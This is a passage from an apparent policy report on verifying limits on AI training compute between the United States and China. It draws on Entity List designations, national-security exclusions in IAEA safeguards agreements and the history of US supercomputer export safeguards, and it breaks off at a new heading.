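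Suppose an agreement required states to declare civil computing but let them withhold military sites. If ownership determined which sites were civil, China would have to declare the national centres, because they are public research institutions. If any weapons work made a site military, China could withhold them and cite the American notices in support. The United States would then have to argue that centres it had accused of military work were civilian enough to inspect. The supercomputers affected would be LineShine and, if it is in Wuxi, OceanLight.

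The American laboratories pose less of a problem because they keep classified and unclassified work on separate machines, such as El Capitan for classified work and Tuolumne for unclassified work. A treaty could treat each machine, rather than each institution, as military or civil. For that to work in China, the centres would have to separate their military and civilian users in the same way, or accept that a machine with both counts as civil.

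### China's objections

China's government responded to the April 2021 listing the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian accused the United States of abusing the idea of national security to suppress Chinese high-tech companies, and said it aimed to keep a scientific monopoly and contain China's development (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on April 9, 2021*, 2021). CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the Commerce Ministry also accused the United States of using state power against foreign enterprises and institutions and endangering global supply chains.

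Zhao did not deny that the centres do weapons work, but this is only weak evidence that they do. The reporter's question described the seven only as supercomputing firms and didn't mention weapons, and governments seldom discuss their nuclear programmes in reply to an accusation. A denial would have been more useful to a treaty negotiator, because it would have made it harder for China to leave the centres out of a declaration on the grounds that they are military sites.

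The complaint about motives has some merit. In its March 2025 release, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed among its objectives restricting China's ability to develop exascale computing for military applications. Because the same machines do civilian science, such a policy will hold back civilian work too. But an accusation can be true even if the state making it has a commercial or strategic motive. The complaint is a good reason to want independent evidence, though it is a weak argument against the specific claim about the Tianhe machines.

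Zhao also predicted that the restrictions would only make China more determined to innovate independently. Later events mostly support this prediction. The Shenzhen centre unveiled LineShine, which uses Chinese-designed processors, five years after the United States listed the centre. The United States also loses information when a centre switches to Chinese chips, because those purchases generate no American licence applications or shipping records.

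### Using the list to check a declaration

The Entity List would be a reasonable place to start asking about sites, since it covers most of the places where outsiders think China's largest known state supercomputers are.

| Machine | Reported site | When the US listed the site | Accusation against the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-3 | Tianjin or, less probably, Guangzhou | February 2015 | Earlier Tianhe machines believed to do nuclear explosive work |
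| OceanLight | Wuxi, though possibly Qingdao | April 2021, for Wuxi | Military or weapons support, not specified |
| LineShine | Shenzhen | April 2021 | Military or weapons support, not specified |
| China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |

If China submitted a register of its computing hardware, American officials could compare it with the Entity List. If the register omitted Wuxi or the Southwest Computing Center, they could ask why with little risk, because the names are already public. Asking about a site known only from a spy or an intercepted message could expose the source, which is the problem that delayed the list in 1997.

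The Entity List notices give no chip counts, speeds or power figures, so officials could not use them to judge whether China had declared all the hardware at a listed site. The uses they state may also be out of date. Even the 2015 accusation concerns machines far smaller than those China runs now, and even if a centre simulated nuclear explosions on Tianhe-2, it might not do so on its successor.

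The addresses also may not show where the computers are. Export officials need to know where someone might ship goods, which could be an office far from the computers. A room in a drug research institute, for example, is unlikely to contain a supercomputer. An inspector would have to ask each organisation where its machines are, including any it rents.

A site's absence from the list isn't good evidence that it does no weapons work. The 1997 fact sheet included a warning to exporters that the list was "not comprehensive", and since then the United States has held back names for diplomatic reasons. The China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer has no publicly known site or owner, so outsiders can't match it to any entry.

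The list also applies only to foreign organisations, so it has no entries for Livermore, Los Alamos or Sandia. A treaty that took its inspection sites from the list would require China to open centres the US had accused, without an equivalent requirement for the US. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the same rule to both countries, such as requiring each to declare every state-owned machine above a given capacity. American officials could still use the Entity List privately to decide which entries in China's declaration to question first.

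## How do nuclear-weapon states keep sensitive sites out of IAEA safeguards?

The United States and China each give the IAEA a list of nuclear facilities it may inspect, and they keep inspectors out of their weapons sites by leaving those sites off the list. Britain, France and Russia have similar agreements. An AI agreement could borrow the wording, which has been in use since the 1970s. But the nuclear agreements don't limit what these five states do with their own nuclear material, so inspectors have never had to use them to catch one of the five cheating. An AI agreement that limited the same states would depend on inspectors being able to catch violations.

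### Why five states need not accept full safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States qualify. Every other member must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under the IAEA's model text, such a state accepts safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, so that inspectors can verify that none of it goes into weapons.

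Kerr and Nikitin write that both the comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol allow the IAEA to enter military facilities in these other states to do its work. In practice, inspectors depend heavily on what a government has declared. If a government refuses them access, the agency's Director General can call for a special inspection, which may need approval from the Board of Governors.

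The NPT doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards. It doesn't ban them from having nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have no ban to verify.

Other countries objected to this during the negotiations, mainly for commercial reasons. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history published with the treaty text, describes the complaint. Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons feared that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear plants and learn their industrial secrets, while American and British competitors faced no inspections. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty.

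On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to IAEA inspectors, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain announced a similar offer two days later. According to the State Department history, the two offers helped persuade the main industrial countries to accept the NPT. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance.

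Inspecting every facility eligible under the offers would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the states without nuclear weapons combined. Australia proposed that the agency fully inspect only facilities that had an advanced design or were sensitive for international competition. Those criteria are sensible if the aim is to treat competing companies fairly, but an inspector checking whether American civil plutonium was going into bombs would have chosen facilities by how much plutonium they held.

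### The American list

These agreements became known as voluntary offer agreements. Britain's was the first and took effect in August 1978, according to *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from Euratom, the European nuclear energy community. The United States signed its agreement in November 1977, and it has been in force since 9 December 1980.

Under the agreement, the United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities not associated with "activities with direct national security significance". The IAEA then chooses which of these facilities to safeguard, and must avoid treating similar American companies differently. The United States can add facilities to the list or remove them "as it deems appropriate", and can withdraw nuclear material from a listed facility.

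Article 1, which contains the exclusion, doesn't define "direct national security significance". The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says the right to remove facilities is for those that become associated with national security work, but Article 1 doesn't set that condition. According to the bureau, the United States has "sole authority" over which facilities are eligible, and the IAEA has sole authority to choose among them.

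The first list had more than 200 facilities, including some owned by the Department of Energy. In early 1981 the IAEA chose two commercial reactors and one fuel factory for full inspection. It switched to two different reactors and a different fuel factory about every two years until 1988. It could also place a facility in a lighter category, in which the operator submitted design information and accounting reports but had no routine inspections. By the end of 1984 every commercial plant that made fuel for American power reactors had been in one of the two categories.

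Inspectors did reach some sensitive technology. In 1983 the United States added a gas centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, to the list. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs. The IAEA selected the plant the following month, and its inspectors had limited rights to enter the centrifuge halls unannounced. Two years later the Department of Energy cancelled the project and the plant came off the list.

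The IAEA has inspected few of the facilities that the United States offers for inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civil nuclear facilities, reported in *International Safeguards* (June 2012) that about 265 of its licensed facilities were eligible. At the time, the IAEA was inspecting only one facility in the country, a Department of Energy storage vault at Savannah River. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, updated in December 2020, reports that inspectors had visited twelve licensed facilities since 1980, fewer than one in twenty of those that had been eligible. That count excludes the Department of Energy's own facilities.

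In 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would also let the IAEA inspect former weapons material that it no longer needed for defence. The IAEA then applied safeguards to highly enriched uranium at Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that makes weapon parts, and to plutonium at Hanford in Washington state. Inspectors can therefore visit one part of a weapons site without having access to the rest. Livermore could similarly declare its unclassified machine, Tuolumne, without declaring the classified El Capitan. But the United States chose which material to offer, and did so only after deciding that its weapons programme didn't need it.

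### Article 1(b) of the Additional Protocol

The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998. NRC describes it as identical to the model other states are asked to sign, except for the national security exclusion in Article 1(b). The exclusion applies wherever the protocol would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to "locations or information associated with such activities".

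Article 1(b) also covers information, which makes it broader than Article 1 of the older agreement, which excludes facilities. The difference would matter for a supercomputer such as El Capitan, whose location is public but whose work is secret. Under a clause worded like Article 1(b), the United States could declare the building and withhold everything about how the machine is used. It could probably also withhold the number of chips in a newer machine such as Mission by arguing that the figure would reveal something about the weapons programme.

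### Who applies the exclusion

American officials decide what to exclude, without needing the IAEA's approval. Under *National security exclusion*, a section of the Defense Department's contracting rules (DFARS), a contractor that has to report an activity under the protocol tells the department's programme manager. The manager can then carry out a security assessment to determine whether and how the IAEA could have access, or send a written case for excluding the location to the treaty office of the relevant agency or part of the department. Under the rule, the United States may declare exclusions "unilaterally", and officials are to consider former activities as well as current ones.

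Congress has made part of the exclusion mandatory. A December 2006 law, now in the U.S. Code under *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, bars the government from declaring under the protocol, or opening to IAEA inspection, any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Officials still decide which sites have that significance. A similar law for AI would apply to the classified machines at the Energy Department's three weapons laboratories.

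The same law bars the government from giving the IAEA Restricted Data or other classified information. American officials must accompany inspectors at all times. Inspectors can't be nationals of countries that the Secretary of State has designated as supporters of international terrorism. The President must have sites that are open to inspection checked at least every five years for weaknesses that could expose secrets.

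Congress was especially strict about environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work. Before the IAEA can take such samples at a particular American location or across a wide area, the President must determine three things and report them to Congress:

- The sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared activities in a state without nuclear weapons.
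- It will not give the IAEA access to locations, activities or information of direct national security significance.
- The United States has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA, or has itself asked for the visit.

The law adds that "setting a good example" doesn't make sampling necessary in this sense. Under these rules, the IAEA could take samples only to practise or improve a method for use elsewhere, not to find out whether the United States was hiding something.

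Congress gets more information about these decisions than the IAEA does. At least 60 days before the first declaration, the President had to send Congress a list of the sites to declare, with reasons, and certify that every agency with a security interest in a site had examined that site. Later changes need the same notice. But these reports only have to cover sites that the President declares or removes from the declaration, so Congress would not learn from them how much the government had left out from the beginning.

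### How the other four agreements compare

The other four nuclear-weapon states also draw up their own lists of facilities, but their commitments differ in scope. Britain's is the closest to the American offer. Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), which replaced the Euratom version on 31 December 2020, Britain accepts safeguards on all nuclear material "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". It can remove facilities from its list for those reasons at any time, but must give advance notice.

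France promises less in its 1978 agreement with the IAEA, which covers only material that France designates (IAEA, *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France*, 1981). France can remove facilities from its list at any time without giving a reason. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)519* (1977) reported that the French government had wanted terms that reflected its special position as a military nuclear power.

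The Soviet agreement, which Russia inherited, is even narrower. In the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985 between the Union* (1985), the Soviet Union offered "some of its peaceful nuclear facilities" as an act of goodwill, and listed several power stations and research reactors. The offer didn't mention enrichment plants or plutonium separation plants, where a state makes the material for weapons.

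China's agreement follows the Soviet one closely. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a 1985 decision to place "its civilian nuclear facilities" under safeguards, but the treaty text, the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), covers only some of those facilities, and China designates which ones. By 2004 China had submitted nine facilities.

| State | In force since | What the state offers | What it can take out | IAEA visits under its Additional Protocol |
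|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | All facilities, except those tied to activities of direct national security significance | Facilities as it sees fit, and material | Yes, subject to the exclusion |
| United Kingdom | 1978 (current text 2020) | All nuclear material, except for national security reasons | Facilities and material, for national security reasons | Yes, for activities linked to states without nuclear weapons |
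| France | 1981 | Material that France designates | Facilities and material, with no reason required | Yes, for activities linked to states without nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 1985 | Some peaceful facilities | Facilities as it sees fit, and material | No |
| China | 1989 | Some civil facilities | Facilities as it sees fit, and material | No |

The last column draws on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024). The center also notes that the British and French protocols have no national security exemption. This concession is limited because those protocols apply only to activities with links to states that have no nuclear weapons. Both countries can still keep material and facilities out of safeguards under their main agreements.

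Britain must have a national security reason to remove a facility from safeguards, which could matter in a dispute. Its agreement sends most disputes over interpretation to three arbitrators, so the IAEA could in principle argue that a removal had nothing to do with national security, though it is hard to imagine Britain letting arbitrators decide what its security requires. France, Russia and China need not give a reason for removing a facility, so the IAEA would have nothing to contest.

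All five states must notify the IAEA when they withdraw nuclear material from safeguards. Under the Russian and Chinese agreements, safeguards on that material end once the state has given notice. The IAEA can't delay the withdrawal or ask for proof of where the material is going.

The IAEA's annual findings reflect these terms. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states covered only material in "selected facilities", which it found had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". The IAEA could have reached the same conclusion if a state had withdrawn all of this material under its agreement and put it into warheads.

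### Why the clause would not transfer easily to AI

The five governments could accept each other's exclusions because none of them relied on the agreements for its security. John Moore, a British energy minister, told Parliament in March 1983 that Britain's agreement "was not intended to provide an assurance to other Governments" that civil material would stay out of defence work (Hansard, 1983). Its purpose was to show that safeguards would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. The preamble to the American agreement gives the same purpose.

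Britain said in the IAEA's *United Kingdom Fissile Material Transparency, Safeguards and Irreversibility Initiatives* that its status under the NPT entitles it to hold nuclear material for national security outside safeguards. An excluded British site can therefore make warheads without breaking the treaty, so the exclusion doesn't conceal a violation.

A computer excluded from a country's declaration could hide a banned training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bar the United States and China from new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. El Capitan, one of the US government's largest computers, could exceed that limit in about 16 hours. If the treaty let the United States leave El Capitan off its list, China could not use the treaty's inspections to check whether the machine was being used for a banned run. The United States would have the same problem with any machine that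 China assigned to its nuclear weapons laboratory.

The right to withdraw facilities could do even more damage than the initial exclusion. Suppose a state declared a commercial data centre with 200,000 H100-equivalents, accepted monitoring for a year, and then gave notice that the site had become important to national security. Monitoring would end immediately under a clause like those in the Russian and Chinese agreements. The data centre would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours at 40 per cent of its rated speed. A state that withdraws reactor fuel still has to process it and build a weapon, which gives its rivals more time to react.

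A nuclear-weapon state that withdraws material from safeguards has to notify the IAEA. Under a similar rule for AI chips, rivals would learn how much declared hardware a state had moved into secret use, but not how much it had kept secret from the start and never declared.

Moore also mentioned an exception. Britain could not withdraw material from safeguards if a foreign supplier had sold it for civil use only. Countries that export AI chips could set a similar condition, requiring buyers to keep the chips under monitoring even if the treaty allowed exclusions. This would do little about El Capitan or LineShine, since neither depends on a foreign chip designer.

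Comprehensive safeguards would be a closer precedent than voluntary offers for an agreement that limited every party. Japan and Germany have promised not to make nuclear weapons, and the IAEA may enter their military sites to check. The United States and China would be in a similar position if they promised not to train large AI models. Neither has accepted nuclear inspections on those terms, so their voluntary offers are poor evidence that they would accept such inspections for AI.

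Voluntary offers would fit better if an AI agreement created two classes of states, for example by letting the United States and China develop advanced AI under their own controls while limiting everyone else. Companies in the other countries would then have the same complaint that Japanese and West German companies had in 1967, and inspections of a few American and Chinese data centres might help to answer it. The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't work this way, since it would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve larger training runs.

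### The case for an exclusion

The exclusion probably helped the agreements through the US Senate, which must consent to treaties by a two-thirds majority. The Senate approved the voluntary offer agreement unanimously in July 1980 and consented to the Additional Protocol in March 2004. The law Congress later passed to carry out the protocol includes a finding, now in the U.S. Code, that the protocol protects the American right to exclude national security locations and activities. The Senate has never voted on a version without that right, so we can't be sure it would have rejected one. Even with the exclusion, the United States took more than ten years after signing the protocol to bring it into force, which suggests that a more intrusive agreement would have been difficult.

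The evidence is stronger that exclusions helped to bring in other countries. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) reconstruct the 1996 and 1997 talks from the meeting records. NNSA paid for their study, which might bias it toward the American position, but they also report other states' objections in detail.

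States without nuclear weapons didn't want to accept new inspections while the five nuclear-weapon states accepted none. Belgium proposed that each of the five choose which measures it could apply. Brazil objected that this was a pick-and-choose approach. Russia argued that fully including the nuclear-weapon states was unrealistic because inspecting their many facilities would be enormously expensive. Britain then presented a text on behalf of the five and said it was the most they would accept.

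Australia tried to give the IAEA more influence by requiring the five nuclear-weapon states to consult it before choosing which measures to accept. China and Russia asked the committee to delete this requirement, and the final text omits it. In May 1997, each of the five told the IAEA's board what it was prepared to do. President Clinton promised to accept the whole protocol except where it involved information or locations of direct national security significance. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the board could not have reached a consensus without these commitments. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports that 143 Additional Protocols were in force by October 2024.

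That is a good argument for letting powerful states keep some sites secret if the aim is to persuade many other countries to accept inspection. It applies less well to the United States and China inspecting each other. In 1997 Germany and Japan were giving up more than the five nuclear-weapon states, and wanted those states to share some of the burden. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would each make concessions mainly in return for limits on the other. Having more countries take part wouldn't compensate China for being unable to check El Capitan, though it would make it harder for either power to move banned work to a third country.

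Allowing exclusions could also keep a state in an agreement it would otherwise leave. The British, Russian and Chinese safeguards agreements all let either side end the agreement with six months' notice if, after consultation, it considers that the agreement no longer serves its purpose. If a government suddenly needed to hide one facility, withdrawing that facility would do much less harm than ending all inspections. Likewise, if a government needed one more computer for weapons work, withdrawing that computer from an AI compute agreement would do much less harm than leaving the agreement.

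El Capitan has only about 0.3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so excluding only a few known weapons machines would leave nearly all of the world's capacity open to inspection. But the American nuclear agreement doesn't limit the number or size of excluded facilities, and the government can remove more from the list later. An AI agreement with the same wording would give the parties no assurance that the excluded share would remain small.

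Voluntary offers could still give inspectors practice. The Soviet agreement lists the improvement of inspection techniques among its aims, and the IAEA gained two years of experience inside the American centrifuge plant at Portsmouth. The United States could offer Frontier or Tuolumne as a test site for checking declarations about large computers, and China could offer a machine at one of its civil centres. Inspectors would learn how long it takes to count tens of thousands of chips and whether they can match a machine's records to its work, without either country opening a weapons laboratory.

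## Have governments checked the use of another country's supercomputers before?

The United States has tried since the 1980s, when it began selling some supercomputers abroad only if the buyer restricted who could use them, kept logs and accepted monitoring. These conditions apparently kept Indian weapons engineers off an American machine in New Delhi. From November 1997, Congress also required officials to visit every fast computer exported to about 50 countries. The visits achieved less, because officials could see where a computer was but not what it was used for, and in the first year the Commerce Department completed a check on only one of the 191 machines sent to China.

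### The Cray in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (Christian Science Monitor, December 1986) reported that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while slower computers needed more than 150 hours. The machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

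The two governments spent a year deadlocked over safeguards. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, and India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. By December 1986, observers widely believed that the United States had dropped both demands, though the terms were secret. India had also looked at a Japanese machine. That probably gave it less bargaining power than it hoped, because the United States and Japan had coordinated their supercomputer export controls since 1984, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress (then called the General Accounting Office).

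The United States refused India's request for Cray's two-processor X-MP/24 but approved the slower, single-processor X-MP/14 in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A month later, an Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the two models had identical processors. A calculation that took the larger machine a week would therefore have taken the smaller one about two, so the lower limit would have slowed forbidden work but not prevented it.

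India signed the contract for the Cray supercomputer in May 1988, and its weather forecasting centre, NCMRWF, inaugurated the machine in March 1989. Martin and Raghuram (1996) reported in *Fray over Cray* that it stayed under direct American security until 1994. In May 1992 the Times of India wrote that scientists had tried to use it for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but were turned away. Auerbach (1993) reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that Cray officials cited the refusal as proof that the safeguards worked.

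Cray's account is decent evidence that the restrictions stopped people who openly asked to do weapons work, but it doesn't show whether an approved weather scientist could have run a missile program and called it something else. Cray also had a commercial reason to tell the story, because it had recently lost a second sale to India.

That sale, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, collapsed in December 1992 after American officials argued about safeguards for two years. India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than the best Crays.

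Gary Milhollin, who ran a think tank that opposed the sale, thought this vindicated the policy, since India had at least been forced to build its own supercomputer. But India could use Param in its nuclear programme without conditions, and the United States no longer knew what India had. In 1998 American officials believed that Param ran at about 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit used in export rules at the time). According to GAO, they had asked to test it and been refused.

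### What buyers promised

The Commerce Department later published a standard set of conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. A buyer that signed the full plan promised to:

- use the computer only for approved activities, and never for nuclear explosives or for missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction
- get American permission before moving the computer, upgrading it or letting anyone use it remotely
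- record who used it and keep the logs for at least two years
- let American officials inspect it at short notice, analyse the programs it had run, and check the logs and the users

In the late 1990s, officials could add to these by choosing from up to 36 conditions, including daily inspection of logs and a quarterly audit by an independent consultant, according to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, a congressional investigation of technology transfers to China.

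The buyer's own security staff did most of this work. They approved the users, inspected the programs and kept the logs, so a government that wanted to cheat could have told them what to write in the logs. American officials were supposed to check for this, but by 1998 they had largely stopped. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and they regarded the safeguards as ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

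An AI agreement could copy most of these conditions, but it would need a different definition of a user. The standard plan restricts "computational access", which means the ability to create, load or run a program. It doesn't cover people who only enter data into an approved program and receive the result, as bank customers do. A weapons designer who asked an approved AI model questions would arguably not count as a user.

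### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In autumn 1995 two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's counterparts to Los Alamos and Livermore. Johnson (1997) described the case to Congress for GAO in *Export Controls*. According to press reports, the laboratories wanted the machines to monitor pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere. The following summer Russia's atomic energy minister asked for a faster model as well, and said openly that it would help to maintain the nuclear stockpile. The United States returned the applications without approving them.

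The laboratories got American computers anyway. From January 1996, exporters could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Russia without a licence, and the exporter decided whether a buyer was civilian. Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70 in autumn 1996 for $650,000. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that they were for environmental research and hadn't known that Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. But a Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the site's product as "development of nuclear weapons", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

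Arzamas-16 obtained IBM computers. Press reports first described one computer and later 16, while GAO counted 17. The computers used many processors in parallel, so the reports may have counted different units. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998).

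The Russian minister announced these sales to the press in January 1997, and Russian officials said the machines would help maintain the nuclear arsenal. No inspector had discovered the sales, and a more discreet government might have kept them secret for years.

The cases also showed the weakness of limiting each computer's speed separately. Johnson estimated that Russian weapons laboratories had previously had no computer faster than about 3,500 MTOPS. If Chelyabinsk-70 linked its new machines, it would have about 9,000, and Russia's other purchases could raise this to about 14,000. Johnson also asked how the United States could detect a switch from civilian to weapons work if it sold a computer to such a laboratory. He offered no method, but said a licence application would at least give officials a chance to design one.

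### The visits that Congress required

Congress responded with a law that took effect on 18 November 1997. Exporters had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern, and the Commerce Department had to check each one after delivery. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for the first year.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed |
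|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| 15 other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Most of the machines that went unchecked were in China. The country had refused visits to check how they were used since the early 1980s, on grounds of sovereignty, and 105 of the machines arrived before it agreed to any visits in June 1998. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese government certificate that the agreement required. The United States was partly at fault, because it didn't make exporters obtain the certificates until early 1999.

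The agreement between the United States and China on checking exported computers was weak. According to the House Select Committee, China treated American requests as non-binding, wanted its own ministry to do the checking, and would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived. The committee called the agreement useless and pointed out that China's earlier refusals had done it little harm, because American companies kept selling to it.

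Allies had reservations too. Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves and passed on the results, rather than letting American officials make the visits.

Visiting officials noted the computer's serial number and looked for upgrades and remote users. They also considered whether security was stricter than a commercial site would need, a reasonable sign of military work. All 104 completed checks were favourable. Another check, unfinished at the time, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

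A favourable result from a visit meant only that someone had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its declared use. GAO reported in 1998 that officials agreed the visits didn't verify what a computer was doing. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories said it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. The visitors had no specialist training in computers. An expert could learn more from a machine's internal data, but GAO judged that this would be costly and intrusive. Johnson (2000) told Congress that the visits still didn't verify use.

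The checks were better at deterring physical theft or resale, and the United States could sometimes recover a diverted computer once it learned of the diversion. In December 1996, a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a civilian institute in China, but the computer went to a buyer in Changsha instead. A Commerce Department official became suspicious and asked the American embassy about the buyer. China's trade ministry first denied any military connection, then said that the real buyer was a company with military ties and that the paperwork was fictitious. Sun got the computer back in November 1997.

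### Why the controls were loosened

The speed limits went out of date quickly. The table draws on GAO, the House Select Committee and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Date | What the limit triggered | MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Treatment as a high-performance computer | 195 |
| January 1996 | Licence for civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and similar countries | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | The same licence | 12,300 |
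| Mid-2000s | Reports on licensed exports after delivery | 190,000 |

The last limit is nearly a thousand times the first, though this gives only a rough idea of the pace because the limits served different purposes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, one aim of the government's review of the rules in the late 1990s was a policy that "would remain effective for at least six months".

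The main argument for the 1996 change came from a Stanford University study that the government commissioned. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control, and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would become so by 1997. Dealers sold small machines in large numbers, and manufacturers lost track of them after about two years as owners replaced them. Buyers could also add processors or link several computers without telling the supplier.

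GAO criticised the study for offering no data to support these conclusions and for not examining how other countries would use the machines. It found that American companies still dominated the world market, and that countries such as China couldn't readily buy comparable computers elsewhere without restrictions. GAO's criticism of the evidence was sound, but the Stanford researchers were right about where the technology was heading, and within four years the government had raised the limits again.

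Commercial interests also mattered. The National Security Agency, which had actively reviewed computer exports, had withdrawn from the debate by 1995, citing the health of the American computer industry. The number of export licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

Much weapons work did not need a fast computer. A Department of Energy study found that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs that a new nuclear state could build. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that someone with a slow computer could run a program for longer or accept a coarser result.

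An AI developer can make up for a slow cluster by training for longer, so a limit on total FLOP, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, is harder to evade than a limit on speed. But inspectors would need to know how long a machine had spent on training, and the visits of the 1990s didn't collect that information.

Small machines could also be harder to watch than large ones. When American agencies considered selling a Cray and some smaller computers to Israeli universities, the Department of Energy supported selling the Cray and opposed selling the others. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that the department thought scientists secretly working on a bomb would be less likely to be caught on a small in-house computer. But one official thought safeguards on the Cray were impossible because so many people would have access to it.

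### Leverage over the buyer

These safeguards depended on the seller's ability to refuse to sell. India accepted conditions on its first Cray because it had nothing comparable, and it still needed the supplier afterwards. It signed a software and hardware maintenance agreement on the same day as the contract, according to the Rajya Sabha (1988). Once India had its own Param supercomputer, it had much less reason to accept American terms. China faced little pressure to admit inspectors because the United States kept selling to it.

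Neither the United States nor China has that kind of leverage over El Capitan or LineShine, since neither machine depends on the other country's chip designers. Each government would have to offer something in return for inspection, most obviously access to its own machines. The United States never offered such access to India, China or Russia, so the history of export safeguards is poor evidence that it would let foreigners read the logs at Livermore.

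If China refused a visit that it had promised in a mutual treaty, the United States could suspend Chinese visits in return. Under the arrangement of June 1998, which was not legally binding, the United States could only have stopped computer sales to China, and American companies would have borne much of the cost.

Export conditions could still help with data centres that use American chips. In August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations continued to require safeguard plans for some computer exports. Under the regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, foreign data centres that want advance approval to buy American hardware must also show they can meet standards for physical, cyber and personnel security.

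## What happens if classified machines are declared, excluded or capped?

If a state reveals more about a classified machine, it can hide less banned AI work there, but its rivals may learn more about its weapons programme. A cap could be a compromise, since it limits the amount of computing while keeping the work secret. But a cap large enough for El Capitan would work only under an agreement that allowed training runs of up to about 10^27 FLOP, and better algorithms could make even that cap too high in little more than six months.

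The table compares five ways of treating El Capitan, with China as the other party.

| Treatment | What China would learn | What the US could still hide | Main risk to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration with inspection | Site, chips and general type of work | Small runs, or training disguised as permitted work | Inspectors learn weapons secrets |
| Declaration without entry | Site and stated number of chips | Anything those chips can do | China tracks the growth of the weapons programme |
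| Sealed declaration | Nothing at first, then selected entries | Anything, until someone opens and checks the records | China breaks the seal |
| Capped allowance | Maximum uninspected capacity | Any run small enough to fit under the cap | The cap also limits weapons simulation |
| Exclusion | Nothing | Anything, on any number of chips | China excludes its own machines too |

### Declaration with inspection

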